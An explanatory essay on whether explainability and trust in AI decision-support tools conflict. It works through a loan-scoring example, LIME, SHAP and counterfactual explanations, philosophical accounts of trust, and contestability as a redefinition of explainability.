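# Redefining explainability so that it does not conflict with trust in AI decision support

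## Decision-support tools, explanations and trust

An AI decision-support tool gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such tools in diagnosis, judges consult them on bail and parole, and lenders use them to estimate who will repay. People usually expect these tools to be both explainable and trusted by their users. In the standard sense, a tool is explainable if a person can understand how it works or why it gave a particular output. Narayanan and Tan (2023) argued in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* that these two demands conflict. One way to avoid the conflict may be to redefine explainability, for example as a property that lets people challenge a decision, hold someone to account for it, or see that good reasons support it.

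### The people around a tool

The decision-maker uses the tool and makes the decision. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about. The developer builds the model and often sells it to the decision-maker's employer. A reviewer (an auditor, complaints handler, regulator or court) may examine the decision afterwards.

Suppose a bank's loan officer enters the details of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the screen shows a score of 58. The score is a model's estimate, out of 100, of the chance that the applicant will repay. The average applicant scores 80, and the bank normally lends at 70 or above. An explanation appears next to the score. The officer can refuse the loan, ask for more documents, or lend anyway.

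In a study by the economist Alex Chan, *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers with an AI's risk predictions to help them. In the main experiment, they divided a real $10,000 loan from a private US lender between two unemployed borrowers, one classed by the AI as low risk and the other as high risk. *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that roughly 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% looked at the explanations when they had the choice. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the predictions than the others were and more likely to skip the explanations, especially if they knew that race and gender might come up. That difference almost disappeared when the experimenters replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Providing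 an explanation therefore doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, and some loan officers may have a motive for not reading it.

### Why many models are opaque

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin pointed out that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are opaque because of their complexity, since their internal state can include millions of interconnected variables. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, is opaque because it is secret. It takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. A bank's scoring model could easily be opaque for both reasons. Narayanan and Tan, drawing on earlier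 work on interpretability, note that even a plain regression formula can puzzle an officer who does not know how the developer selected and processed the inputs.

People usually justify complicated models by their accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires giving up interpretability, at least where the data come as a table of meaningful columns. She cites data from Broward County, Florida, where a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Lundberg and Lee have in mind all kinds of data, including images. A loan file, which lists income, debts and missed payments,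 is much closer to the data Rudin describes. Lenders may have complicated models anyway, because good simple ones take expertise and heavy computation to find and are hard to charge licence fees for.

### What the loan officer might see

If the bank used an interpretable model, the officer could read the model itself. Rudin gives the example of a five-line scoring sheet for the risk of reoffending. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests, for instance, and subtracts one for being 40 or older at release. The total runs from −1 to 4, which corresponds to a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%. An algorithm chose the lines and points from data, but anyone can check the total by hand. A loan officer could have a similar sheet for debts, income and missed payments.

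With a black box, the officer needs a post hoc explanation of the output. A separate method produces this explanation afterwards by approximating or probing the model. Two of the best-known methods produce feature attributions, which give each input a weight.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works without access to the inside of the model. It generates many altered copies of the application, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. LIME picks the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the model f on cases near the applicant x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The officer would see a short list showing that debts and income lowered the score and a long spell in one job raised it.

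SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, divides up the gap between the average prediction and this one. It starts from the average, brings in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The order can change the amounts, so SHAP averages over every possible order (in practice, it approximates that average). The parts always add up to the score:

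f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the average and each other φ is one feature's share. For the applicant above, the officer might see 80 for the average, −14 for debts, −12 for income and +4 for eight years with the same employer, which add up to 58. The method comes from game theory, where the shares are called Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive attribution meets all three of these conditions: the shares sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same amount or more.

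Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain variables had certain values, and that the score would have been different if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The explanation contains no weights, and ideally it changes the values as little as possible. Our officer might read that the applicant would have qualified with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Several such statements can be true at once (smaller debts might also have been enough), and Wachter and colleagues think it is often better to give a varied set than only the smallest change, because some changes are more realistic for a given person than others.

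LIME and SHAP both explain a model by approximating it with a simpler one. The differences between the two models matter a good deal when someone wants to use the explanation to challenge a decision.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A traveller with an early flight sets an alarm clock and also asks a friend to ring at five. The traveller relies on both in planning the morning, but would be disappointed if the clock's battery died and would have a different sort of complaint if the friend promised to ring and then didn't bother.

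In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on their good will, which mere reliance does not require. Failed reliance disappoints us, but when trust is broken we can be betrayed, or at least feel let down. Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have betrayed them. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. For example, after someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may still shop there because they have nowhere else to buy food.

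Trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. A nervous traveller who has asked a friend for a wake-up call may set three alarms as well, even though the friend is entirely dependable. Conversely, people may trust a charming friend who is unreliable.

Philosophers have objected to the good-will part of Baier's account. People seem to trust strangers without assuming good will, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. The betrayal test may also have exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car half expecting the teenager to misuse it, hoping that being trusted will teach responsibility. If it goes badly, they are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed. Some theorists drop the distinction between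 trust and reliance, and count any reliance that we think is low-risk as trust.

Trust in software is harder to explain, because a scoring model has no good will to depend on. Some writers conclude that people can rely on such a tool but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, suggest that people who depend on a technology rely on the thing itself and also trust its supplier, who can betray them. Narayanan and Tan leave open whether a tool can deserve trust and use Baier's contrast only as a marker of the user's attitude. If the officer feels betrayed, and not merely annoyed, when a score turns out to be badly wrong, that is a sign that the officer had been trusting the tool. This approach seems more useful for decision-support tools, because it allows that a user's trust can be real even if it is mistaken.

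*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) defines reliance as behaviour that follows from a system's advice, and trust as a psychological attitude, best measured with questionnaires. ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI".) An officer who doesn't trust a model may still rely on it, refusing everyone who scores below 70 because the manager questions exceptions. Some people also say they trust a system and then ignore its advice. Researchers have often treated trust and reliance as the same thing. In one experiment that Scharowski and colleagues discuss, Lai and Tan counted how often people went along with a machine's prediction, called this trust, and found that explanations raised it. In another, Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale and found that explanations had no effect. These results may be compatible, since the first experiment measured reliance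 and the second measured trust.

### Why people want explanations

Narayanan and Tan describe the common view that developers should make AI systems explainable so that decision-makers will trust and therefore accept them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, for example, set up a programme on explainable AI in 2016 to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Ribeiro and colleagues warn at the start of their LIME paper that people will not use a model they do not trust. Lundberg and Lee write that correct interpretation produces "appropriate user trust", and Wachter and colleagues call trust essential if society is to accept algorithmic decisions. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed it under transparency and explainability, and many of the 108 simply assumed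 that these build trust.

A bank that has paid for a tool may want its officers to trust it more. "Appropriate" trust, in DARPA's wording, is a different aim, because it is trust that matches how trustworthy the tool is. For a bad tool, that would mean less trust.

The common view has modest empirical support. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This correlation is statistically solid but small, since differences in explainability account for only roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies used surveys and questionnaires, so the figure mostly reflects how people feel about a tool and is weak evidence of whether they follow it.

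There would be other reasons to want explanations even if the correlation were zero, such as catching errors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test examples. LIME showed, as the accuracy figure alone could not, that the classifier was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

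Explanations can also help a decision-maker combine a score with facts that the model lacks. In a second experiment by Chan, an AI labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more valuable, because it could show whether the harmless gap was behind the label, but the amount participants would pay for one fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters walked them through this reasoning. Chan also found, in the lending experiment, that participants overrode the AI more often when explanations showed that it was marking down women or non-White borrowers.

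The applicant has different reasons for wanting an explanation. People cannot give informed consent to a process if they have no idea what it does with their details. Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation might do for a decision-subject: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show what they could change to get a better result next time. The last two are easy to confuse, but an applicant who tries to earn £45,000 accepts the refusal as correct, while one who contests it claims that the bank got it wrong.

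Explanations also matter for responsibility. Narayanan and Tan note that after a harmful malfunction, explanations can help people trace what happened and prevent a repeat, even if the decision-maker had long since stopped reading them. The fault may be a simple typing error. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. A prisoner could serve extra years because of such an error, and the company that sold the score would lose nothing.

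## Why explainability and trust seem to require opposite attitudes

An explanation can expose an error in a tool's output, but only if somebody reads it critically. Narayanan and Tan build their argument on this fact. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. Explanations serve the moral purposes people want them for only if the decision-maker carefully monitors the tool and reflects critically on what its explanations say (a deliberative attitude).
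2. To trust a tool is to be disposed to put questions about its reliability out of mind (an unquestioning attitude).
3. One person cannot hold both attitudes towards the same tool at the same time.
4. People ask decision-makers both to make this use of explanations and to trust the tool.

If all four are true, decision-makers cannot do everything people ask of them. Narayanan and Tan call this an "intractable implementation gap", because an organisation can adopt both principles on paper but its staff cannot put both into practice.

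According to this argument, explanations may create trust, and the problem begins when they do. Suppose a loan officer reads explanations of the bank's model for six months, becomes convinced that the model is sound, and stops reading them. Later, an explanation shows that the model has counted the same debt twice, but the officer trusts the model and refuses the loan without reading the explanation.

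Narayanan and Tan give the example of Zoe, a clinician who uses a prescribing tool. They think someone like Zoe could easily take part in developing such a tool by helping to turn her clinical experience into the model's parameters. If she then believes the tool suits her needs, she is more likely to keep an unquestioning attitude towards it. This would be awkward for a hospital, because a clinician who helped build the tool is also unusually well placed to spot its mistakes.

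### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

The account of trust in this argument comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Most philosophers since Baier have assumed that we can trust only people and groups, because only they can have good will, respond to our needs or make commitments. Nguyen thinks there is also another kind of trust, which we can have towards ropes, ladders and the ground.

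Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but checks it before every step. On a pavement, the same person walks while thinking about something else. The walker relies on the ground in both places but trusts it only on the pavement. Nguyen noticed a similar difference after another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on. He still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of their good will, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

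A beginning climber may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still worry about the rope halfway up a wall. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers jump off just above their last anchor point, repeatedly, until it bores them. They then stop thinking about the rope and can give the climb their full attention. They had good reasons to trust the rope from the start, but they began to trust it only when they stopped asking whether it would hold.

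Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. Trusting a source of information therefore means not questioning what it provides on a given subject. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and is also disposed to turn aside questions about that acceptance. Nguyen models this on the philosopher Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which someone intends to do something and also intends not to let anything deflect them.

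People give up this kind of trust only for fairly strong reasons. A person who has decided where to have dinner doesn't reconsider each time their bank balance changes a little, though they would if the restaurant caught fire. Similarly, a person who trusts the tool ignores many small considerations without weighing them, though these would count against the tool if the person assessed it. Nguyen thinks people with limited time and attention have to treat many things this way. He is more confident that this kind of trust exists than he is about the details of his account.

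Nguyen also uses the account to explain why people can feel betrayed by objects. We can feel betrayed by our own memory when it starts to fail, although it never promised us anything, because it is part of how we think and act. An outside thing becomes part of how we think and act in a similar way when we trust it. For example, Nguyen and his wife share an online shopping list that works almost as a second memory. Whoever is at the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added each item or whether it was a mistake. Someone whose bookshelf collapses is only annoyed, because the shelf was never part of their activity to the same degree.

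A loan officer who trusts a score in this sense accepts that the applicant has a 58% chance of repaying, much as they would accept a phone number they remembered, and makes the decision without checking the score. Skipping the check saves time, but it also lets any error in the score pass directly into the decision. Nguyen does not object to such trust in general, but he warns that people can be gullible about technology and build new devices into their thinking too quickly. Complex software carries an extra risk because its makers can change how it works without the user noticing.

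### Trust as not monitoring

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. Monitoring includes anything a user does to find out whether an output is right, such as asking a colleague or analysing past errors. They find the same idea in the philosopher Onora O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, in which she warned that tighter controls on institutions may damage the public trust they are supposed to restore, because control expresses a lack of trust.

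Ferrario and Loi describe four physicians who use a medical AI. They differ in how much they monitor the AI and in whether they have a well-founded belief that it is trustworthy. Such a belief is well founded if good evidence supports it and the physician holds it because the AI really is trustworthy.

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief in the tool** | The trained physician has used the tool many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its workings with the engineers. This is trust in the full sense. | The careful physician thinks the tool does what its makers promise, but only under the supervision of someone who can catch obvious errors. |
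| **No well-founded belief in the tool** | The enthusiast relies on the tool because colleagues like it or the interface is pleasant. This is trust without good grounds. | The sceptic started the job a few days ago, has never used the tool and checks everything. There is little or no trust. |

On this account, explanations foster trust only if they give users a well-founded belief in the tool and so lead them to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do either. An explanation describes how a model arrived at an output, whereas evidence of reliability comes from testing the model on many cases. A physician who uses explanations to check outputs is also monitoring the tool, and is therefore not trusting it. Narayanan and Tan present their argument as an extension of this work on when explanations create trust. They ask whether explanations can still serve their purpose once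 a user trusts the tool.

The two accounts of trust differ when people want to check but can't. A loan officer with five minutes for each file may worry about every score and follow it anyway. The officer does very little monitoring but, by Nguyen's definition, doesn't trust the tool, because the officer keeps questioning it. Ferrario and Loi can partly accommodate this case. They say that a physician lacks full trust in a tool if they want to supervise it but aren't free to, because their belief in the tool isn't the reason they don't monitor it. Their account is easier to apply in research, because counting how often a user opens an explanation is much easier than observing a disposition. But a user may leave an explanation unopened out of trust, haste or, as in Chan's lending experiment, a wish not to know.

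### How much questioning explanations need

Ferrario and Loi give an example that supports the first premise well. A dermatologist looks at a picture of a skin lesion and disagrees with the AI about whether it is cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then highlights the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction, which are far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that the AI is probably wrong in this case and follows their own judgement. The highlighted image was useful only because a doctor with the right background knowledge checked whether it made sense.

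*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of systems in which people oversee or correct AI, argues conversely that oversight becomes superficial without adequate explanations, since people cannot meaningfully evaluate outputs they do not understand. If both points are right, explanations and scrutiny depend on each other.

The first premise, however, is too broad. As Narayanan and Tan accept, explanations can help applicants and investigators even if the loan officer never reads them. Developers can also use explanations to find and fix faults before anyone relies on the tool. Ferrario and Loi agree that this can make a model more reliable, but they add that the physician's trust should then rest on the improved model's test results, regardless of how the developers found the faults.

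The premise therefore holds only for purposes that depend on the decision-maker's own judgement, such as catching an error in the case at hand or taking account of facts that the model lacks. Explanation has other moral purposes too, but these purposes are much of the reason for having a person make the final decision. This limit is also a reason to consider new concepts of explainability, since the officer might have to do much less when an explanation mainly serves the applicant or a reviewer.

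### Whether trust means not questioning

Many researchers would reject the second premise because they use "trust" differently. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) surveys definitions from psychology and from research on automation. Automation researchers usually aim for "appropriate" or "calibrated" trust, which matches the system's performance. Too much trust leads to overreliance, and too little leads people to ignore a useful tool. One definition quoted in the paper describes appropriate trust as a user's ability to know when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to.

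If trust means only that, explainability does not conflict with it. An explanation that reveals a mistake lowers the officer's trust in that output, as calibration requires.

Trust has no single standard meaning that would settle the matter. *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on healthcare AI, classifies 12 of them as treating trust as a belief or confidence in the system, and finds that 19 describe it as an attitude, emphasizing the user's willingness to trust. Some of the papers point out that people can be willing to trust a system that does not deserve it. Narayanan and Tan acknowledge that much empirical work equates trust with appropriate reliance, and that anyone who wants to keep the two strictly separate needs an argument against that work.

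The best argument is probably that appropriate reliance is a pattern of behaviour that very different attitudes can produce. If a tool makes no mistakes for a year, an officer who checks every score and one who checks none could follow exactly the same advice, and both would have relied on the tool appropriately. They would behave differently only when the tool started to fail. A bank that asks its officers to rely on a tool appropriately has therefore not told them how much to question it.

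*Interacting with fallible AI*, a study of how people respond to an AI's misclassifications, makes a similar point about measurement. A person may be willing to rely on an AI because they have an accurate idea of what it can do or because they have no idea what it can do, and measuring how much they trust it does not show which.

The second premise holds for one common kind of trust but not for some others. A bank or regulator that wants only appropriate reliance is not asking people for incompatible attitudes, though it still has the difficult practical task of getting them to notice when a tool is wrong.

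### Whether one person can do both

Even if trust means not questioning, it comes in degrees, as Nguyen says, because a disposition can be stronger or weaker. A loan officer with a mild disposition not to question the scores could still read the explanation in every tenth case. This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, because the more readily the officer questions the tool, the less the officer trusts it. Ferrario and Loi say the same about monitoring. So the officer cannot hold both attitudes fully but can hold each to some degree, which may be enough for routine loans.

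Nguyen also distinguishes distrust, which is active questioning, from a neutral state in which a person has no settled tendency to question or not to question. He is in this neutral state on an average hiking path, where he may walk for a while without worrying but will look down if the path gets bumpy. The careful monitoring that Narayanan and Tan describe is close to distrust. Some uses of explanation may need only the neutral state, which is much less tiring than constant suspicion. But the neutral state is not trust either, because a person in it has no settled tendency to hold back questions.

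A stronger objection is that people can trust a source in general while doubting it on a particular occasion. Nguyen gives the example of a friend who knows everything about films. If Nguyen finds good evidence that the friend is wrong about the cast of one film, he will question that claim and still accept the others. By the same reasoning, an officer might trust a scoring model and still question a score of 20 for an applicant with a high income and no debts.

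*Caveat Usor* (2023), a short paper whose title means "let the user beware", turns this into a general policy. It accepts that people can have an unquestioning attitude towards AI systems, and recommends combining this with epistemic vigilance, the disposition to suspend that attitude temporarily when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. Vigilance does not include searching for such signs, which *Caveat Usor* regards as incompatible with trust.

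This seems to be the best reply to the third premise, but it leaves some conflict. A vigilant officer can deal with errors that have visible signs, but some errors have none. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier for posts about religion produced normal-looking outputs while relying on words in the message headers. A model that takes a few points off every woman's score might also look normal to someone reviewing one applicant at a time. To find such errors, someone has to read explanations even when nothing seems wrong.

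A bank could automate part of the search by having a second program flag suspicious explanations. The officer could then keep trusting the first program until a flag appears, but would also be trusting the second program to find the errors that matter.

General questions about a system are easier to combine with trust than questions about single outputs. Nguyen imagines Esi, a scientist who studies how memory fails and admits that her own is fallible. She still trusts it as long as she does not question her memory of breakfast or her next appointment. Similarly, an officer could read the model's test results and ask hard questions about its training data while accepting each score. But LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are usually about single outputs, so an officer who gets one with every application is encouraged to question each score, which trust excludes. An interpretable model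 such as Rudin's scoring sheet fits better with trust, because the officer can study its rules once, outside any particular case.

The officer might also do all the questioning before starting to trust. Nguyen allows this, since a climber can decide to trust a rope because it has held many times. The trained physician in Ferrario and Loi's table has done something similar. Ferrario and Loi also consider the objection that monitoring can increase trust if all goes well, and reply that this does not turn the monitored interactions into trusting ones. Explanations can justify more trust later only if they helped someone improve the model and other tests confirm the improvement.

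Checking in advance works for faults that can already be found. It does not help with an applicant who spent a two-year gap in employment studying, because nobody knew about that applicant when the bank ran the checks. Nor does it help if the supplier later changes the model or the economy changes. The bank could repeat the checks every few months, and its officers could trust the tool in between. That would be sensible for many tools, but no one would examine the explanations of decisions made between checks.

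Peters and Visser propose another way of having both. They cite evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, and suggest that users need enough trust to use a tool and a healthy distrust to catch its mistakes. People can be willing to rely on something while looking for reasons not to. But the proposal avoids the conflict by using a different concept of trust, a willingness to rely rather than an unquestioning attitude.

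The remaining conflict is between accepting each output without question and searching each explanation for hidden errors. One person cannot do both with the same output. Trust and scrutiny are often compatible when people want a weaker form of either one.

### Who asks for both

In another article, on why explanations often fail to raise trust, Atf and Lewis repeat that explainability calls for critical assessment, while full trust means not constantly doubting the AI. They conclude that the two cannot coexist without conflict. They treat this as background and do not ask whether anyone demands full trust.

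Some official bodies don't want users to trust AI unquestioningly. DARPA asked for users to trust appropriately. Health Education England's *Factors affecting confidence in AI during CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision-making) warns that a little familiarity with AI can be dangerous if it leads to "an unquestioning preference for AI-derived information".

Elsewhere, the two demands appear together. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a study of AI that helps decide which emergency patients are most urgent, proposes that nurses will view using the system more favourably if they find it explainable. It also says that nurses remain responsible for judging urgency and may have to justify accepting or overriding a recommendation. A hospital that takes this view hopes that explanations will make nurses more comfortable with the system and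 that nurses will keep questioning it. These hopes can be compatible, but the hospital hasn't told nurses how much questioning is enough.

The work may also require trust, even if no written rule does, because the tool saves very little time if an officer has to re-examine every score. Explanation may also be impossible in some cases. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and finds that it can fail even when the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and has the same interests as the listener. More knowledgeable explainers may even find it harder to explain their insights. The paper concludes that people may permanently need to trust AI. At most, this shows that users must accept some outputs they do not understand. They could do so based on test results, and keep monitoring those results closely.

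Philosophers disagree about whether such acceptance can count as appropriate trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, holds that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have sound inductive grounds, which would presumably include a good record. Ning Fan replied that the opacity of these systems makes them unfit to be trusted, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, has since defended Baron's position. If Baron is right, a bank's officers can be justified in trusting a model without explanations. The bank may still want explanations to catch errors in particular cases, and this is the use that conflicts with unquestioning trust.

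An organisation can also decide not to demand trust. Atf and Lewis, drawing on earlier work, distinguish trust enforcement, which uses selected information to make people trust a system, from trust empowerment, which gives people all the information they need to decide for themselves. A bank that chooses trust empowerment does not ask its officers for any particular amount of trust, so the fourth premise would be false of that bank. Its officers might still come to trust the tool and stop reading the explanations.

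### Ways out of the conflict

Narayanan and Tan suggest that people may need different concepts of trust or explainability, or an arrangement in which some people trust and others deliberate.

Some researchers are trying to change the concept of trust. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* defines trust as a provisional and revisable attitude, based on such things as evidence, performance and ways to correct mistakes. A person could trust a system in this sense and still read its explanations critically every day. But this kind of trust no longer saves much attention, and saving attention was Nguyen's explanation of why people need to trust at all. Officers may also slip into the older kind of trust, whatever definition their employer adopts.

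A more drastic proposal is to stop applying the word "trust" to AI. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust helps people overcome their vulnerability only if the trusted party can respond to it. Narrow AI systems cannot, so the paper concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond and be held responsible. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that restricting trust to agents makes it harder to say that we distrust a machine. A change of vocabulary also would not change the loan officer's attitude or make the officer read the explanation.

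Dividing the tasks is more promising where strong institutions already exist. Narayanan and Tan observe that medicine has powerful and well-resourced regulators, who might review and validate a tool like Zoe's and decide how far she should be liable for its errors. Zoe could then trust the tool while the regulator questioned it. A bank's audit team could read a sample of explanations each week. Patients and applicants might trust the user and the tool as a pair because the user does not fully trust the tool. A regulator or audit team can find patterns that no single user would see, such as lower scores for women, but it will usually miss isolated mistakes in individual files.

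The remaining option is to redefine explainability in terms of contesting, answering for or justifying decisions. Some critics will say that this merely changes the subject. Whether they are right depends on the details of each proposal, and three questions help to compare them:

- **Does it keep the moral point of explanation?** People want explanations so that mistakes come to light, applicants can respond to decisions and somebody takes responsibility. If a new definition removed the conflict by counting any paragraph of text next to a score as an explanation, it would also remove the reason for wanting one.
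- **What attitude does it ask of the decision-maker?** A definition that leaves the questioning to applicants or reviewers may allow the officer to trust the tool. One that requires the officer to defend every score may demand even more scrutiny than the standard sense of explainability does, and so make the conflict worse.
- **Can anyone achieve it?** LIME and SHAP only approximate a complicated model, so a definition that depends on knowing exactly why the model gave a score may be out of reach for many tools. A definition that depends on people challenging decisions needs applicants who know that they can do so, and staff with the time and authority to put mistakes right.

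## Explainability as the means to contest a decision

Under one proposed redefinition, a system is explainable to the extent that it gives people what they need to challenge its decisions. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, call this "effective contestability" and apply it to medical diagnosis. An explanation then succeeds if a patient can use it to dispute the diagnosis, even if neither the patient nor the doctor understands the model.

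To contest a decision, people sometimes need information that is not an explanation in the ordinary sense. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving decision-subjects information that can support a demand to revoke a decision, where revoking includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. If a bank tells an applicant that the model's score for them is very uncertain, it hasn't explained the score, but it has given the applicant a reason to ask for a review. The information must show a serious possibility of error, but it need not prove that the decision was wrong.

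For simplicity, Huang and Grote assume that the computer makes the decision alone. When a loan officer makes it using the computer's score, the applicant also has to find out how the officer used the score. The officer may have misused a sound score or made up for a faulty one.

### Recourse, appeal and override

A company offers recourse when it tells a rejected job applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview. This advice assumes that the decision was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, present contestability as the counterpart to recourse for decisions that may be wrong. Unlike recourse, which is cooperative, contesting a decision is adversarial, and the company may have reasons to hide its mistakes.

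Recourse and contesting a decision also require different facts. Applicants can't act on being told that they would have got an interview if they were three years younger, so a recourse tool should leave such statements out. But for an applicant who suspects age discrimination, that statement could be the most useful information the company can provide.

People with a right of appeal may still lack the information they need to argue against a decision. Ploug and Holm call the bare right to contest empty, because a patient gets nowhere by saying "I disagree". People can also receive a full explanation but have nowhere to send a complaint. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, therefore distinguish contestability from explainability by its focus on action rather than mere understanding. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*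 (2025) describes a procedure from Lyons and colleagues that addresses both problems. The organisation tells the person about the decision and their ability to contest it, explains the decision, provides a way to lodge a challenge, and then carries out a review.

Loan officers can usually overrule a score, but this alone doesn't make the system contestable, because applicants can't make an officer do it. If an officer overrules a score without telling anyone why, the model will also keep making the same mistake. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) argues that contestability takes more than human intervention. It calls for a dialogue between the people affected and the people who run the system, throughout the system's life, and for organisations to monitor challenges for signs of wider flaws.

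### Who does the contesting

How much a decision-maker must do to make decisions contestable depends on who is supposed to contest them. *Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, considers professional users, such as lawyers using software that sorts documents for a court case. The software gets its rules from data instead of from experts, and the rules are often opaque and can change over time, so a lawyer can't learn them just once. Kluttz and colleagues think explanations are not enough. People who rely on explanations tend to think of challenges as something outside ordinary use, such as appeals, while a contestable system should let professionals challenge it as they work, with the aim of "questioning rather than acquiescence".

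Kluttz and colleagues borrow three design principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a machine-learning tool for assessing and training psychotherapists. Developers should release a system in stages to expert users and collect their feedback. Users should be able to trace each prediction back to what produced it. They should also be able to record disagreements, which can help to reveal harm to vulnerable people. For example, a loan officer might be able to change the applicant's income on a screen and see how the score changes, record disagreements, and help decide where the bank sets its cut-off. Kluttz and colleagues describe this as a research agenda, with no settled techniques yet.

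This version makes the conflict with trust worse. An officer can glance at an ordinary explanation and move on, but this kind of system works only if its users keep probing it, and an officer with an unquestioning attitude would leave the box empty. Kluttz and colleagues want the challenge and recalibration to be ongoing, so the bank could not meet their aim by confining the probing to the first few months and letting officers trust the tool afterwards. They would probably accept that this leaves little room for trust, since their concern is deference to software. They cite a 1981 ruling in which a US appeals court refused to excuse pilots who had relied on the graphics of a misleading chart and disregarded its printed figures.

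Ploug and Holm instead have the patient do the contesting, after the diagnosis. The doctor can rely on the tool in routine cases without doubting each output, but has to treat an output as possibly wrong once a patient objects to it. This is much easier to combine with trust in Nguyen's sense, because people with an unquestioning attitude still reconsider when they have a fairly strong reason, and a well-supported objection is often strong enough. *Caveat Usor* similarly advises suspending trust when signs of malfunction appear, but here the sign comes from the decision-subject. It may be a fact the decision-maker could not have known, such as what a loan applicant was doing during a two-year gap in employment.

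Even so, a person who has trusted a tool for years may find it hard to take an objection seriously. Experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggest a related difficulty. Participants judged legal cases from testimonies, with an AI's assessment as support. When the AI was wrong, participants who judged a case before seeing its assessment came closer to what the testimonies indicated than those who judged it afterwards. A bank would therefore do well to pass each challenge to a colleague who forms a view of the file before seeing the score.

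### What a clinician must be able to say

Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest four aspects of an AI-supported diagnosis. They base this on patients' rights to privacy and to protect themselves against discrimination and harm. They work out what a patient would need to know to contest each aspect, and arrive at 13 statements that someone must be able to make on request.

| What the patient may contest | What the clinician must be able to say |
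|---|---|
| **Use of personal data** | Which types of data about the patient the diagnosis used, and where they came from |
| **Bias** | What data the developers trained the system on, who labelled those data, and which kinds of bias someone has tested for |
| **Performance** | How well the system performs, which tests showed this, which inputs mattered most to this diagnosis, what the alternatives are and how probable each is, and what would lead to a new assessment |
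| **Division of labour** | What the AI did, what the health professionals did, and who is legally responsible |

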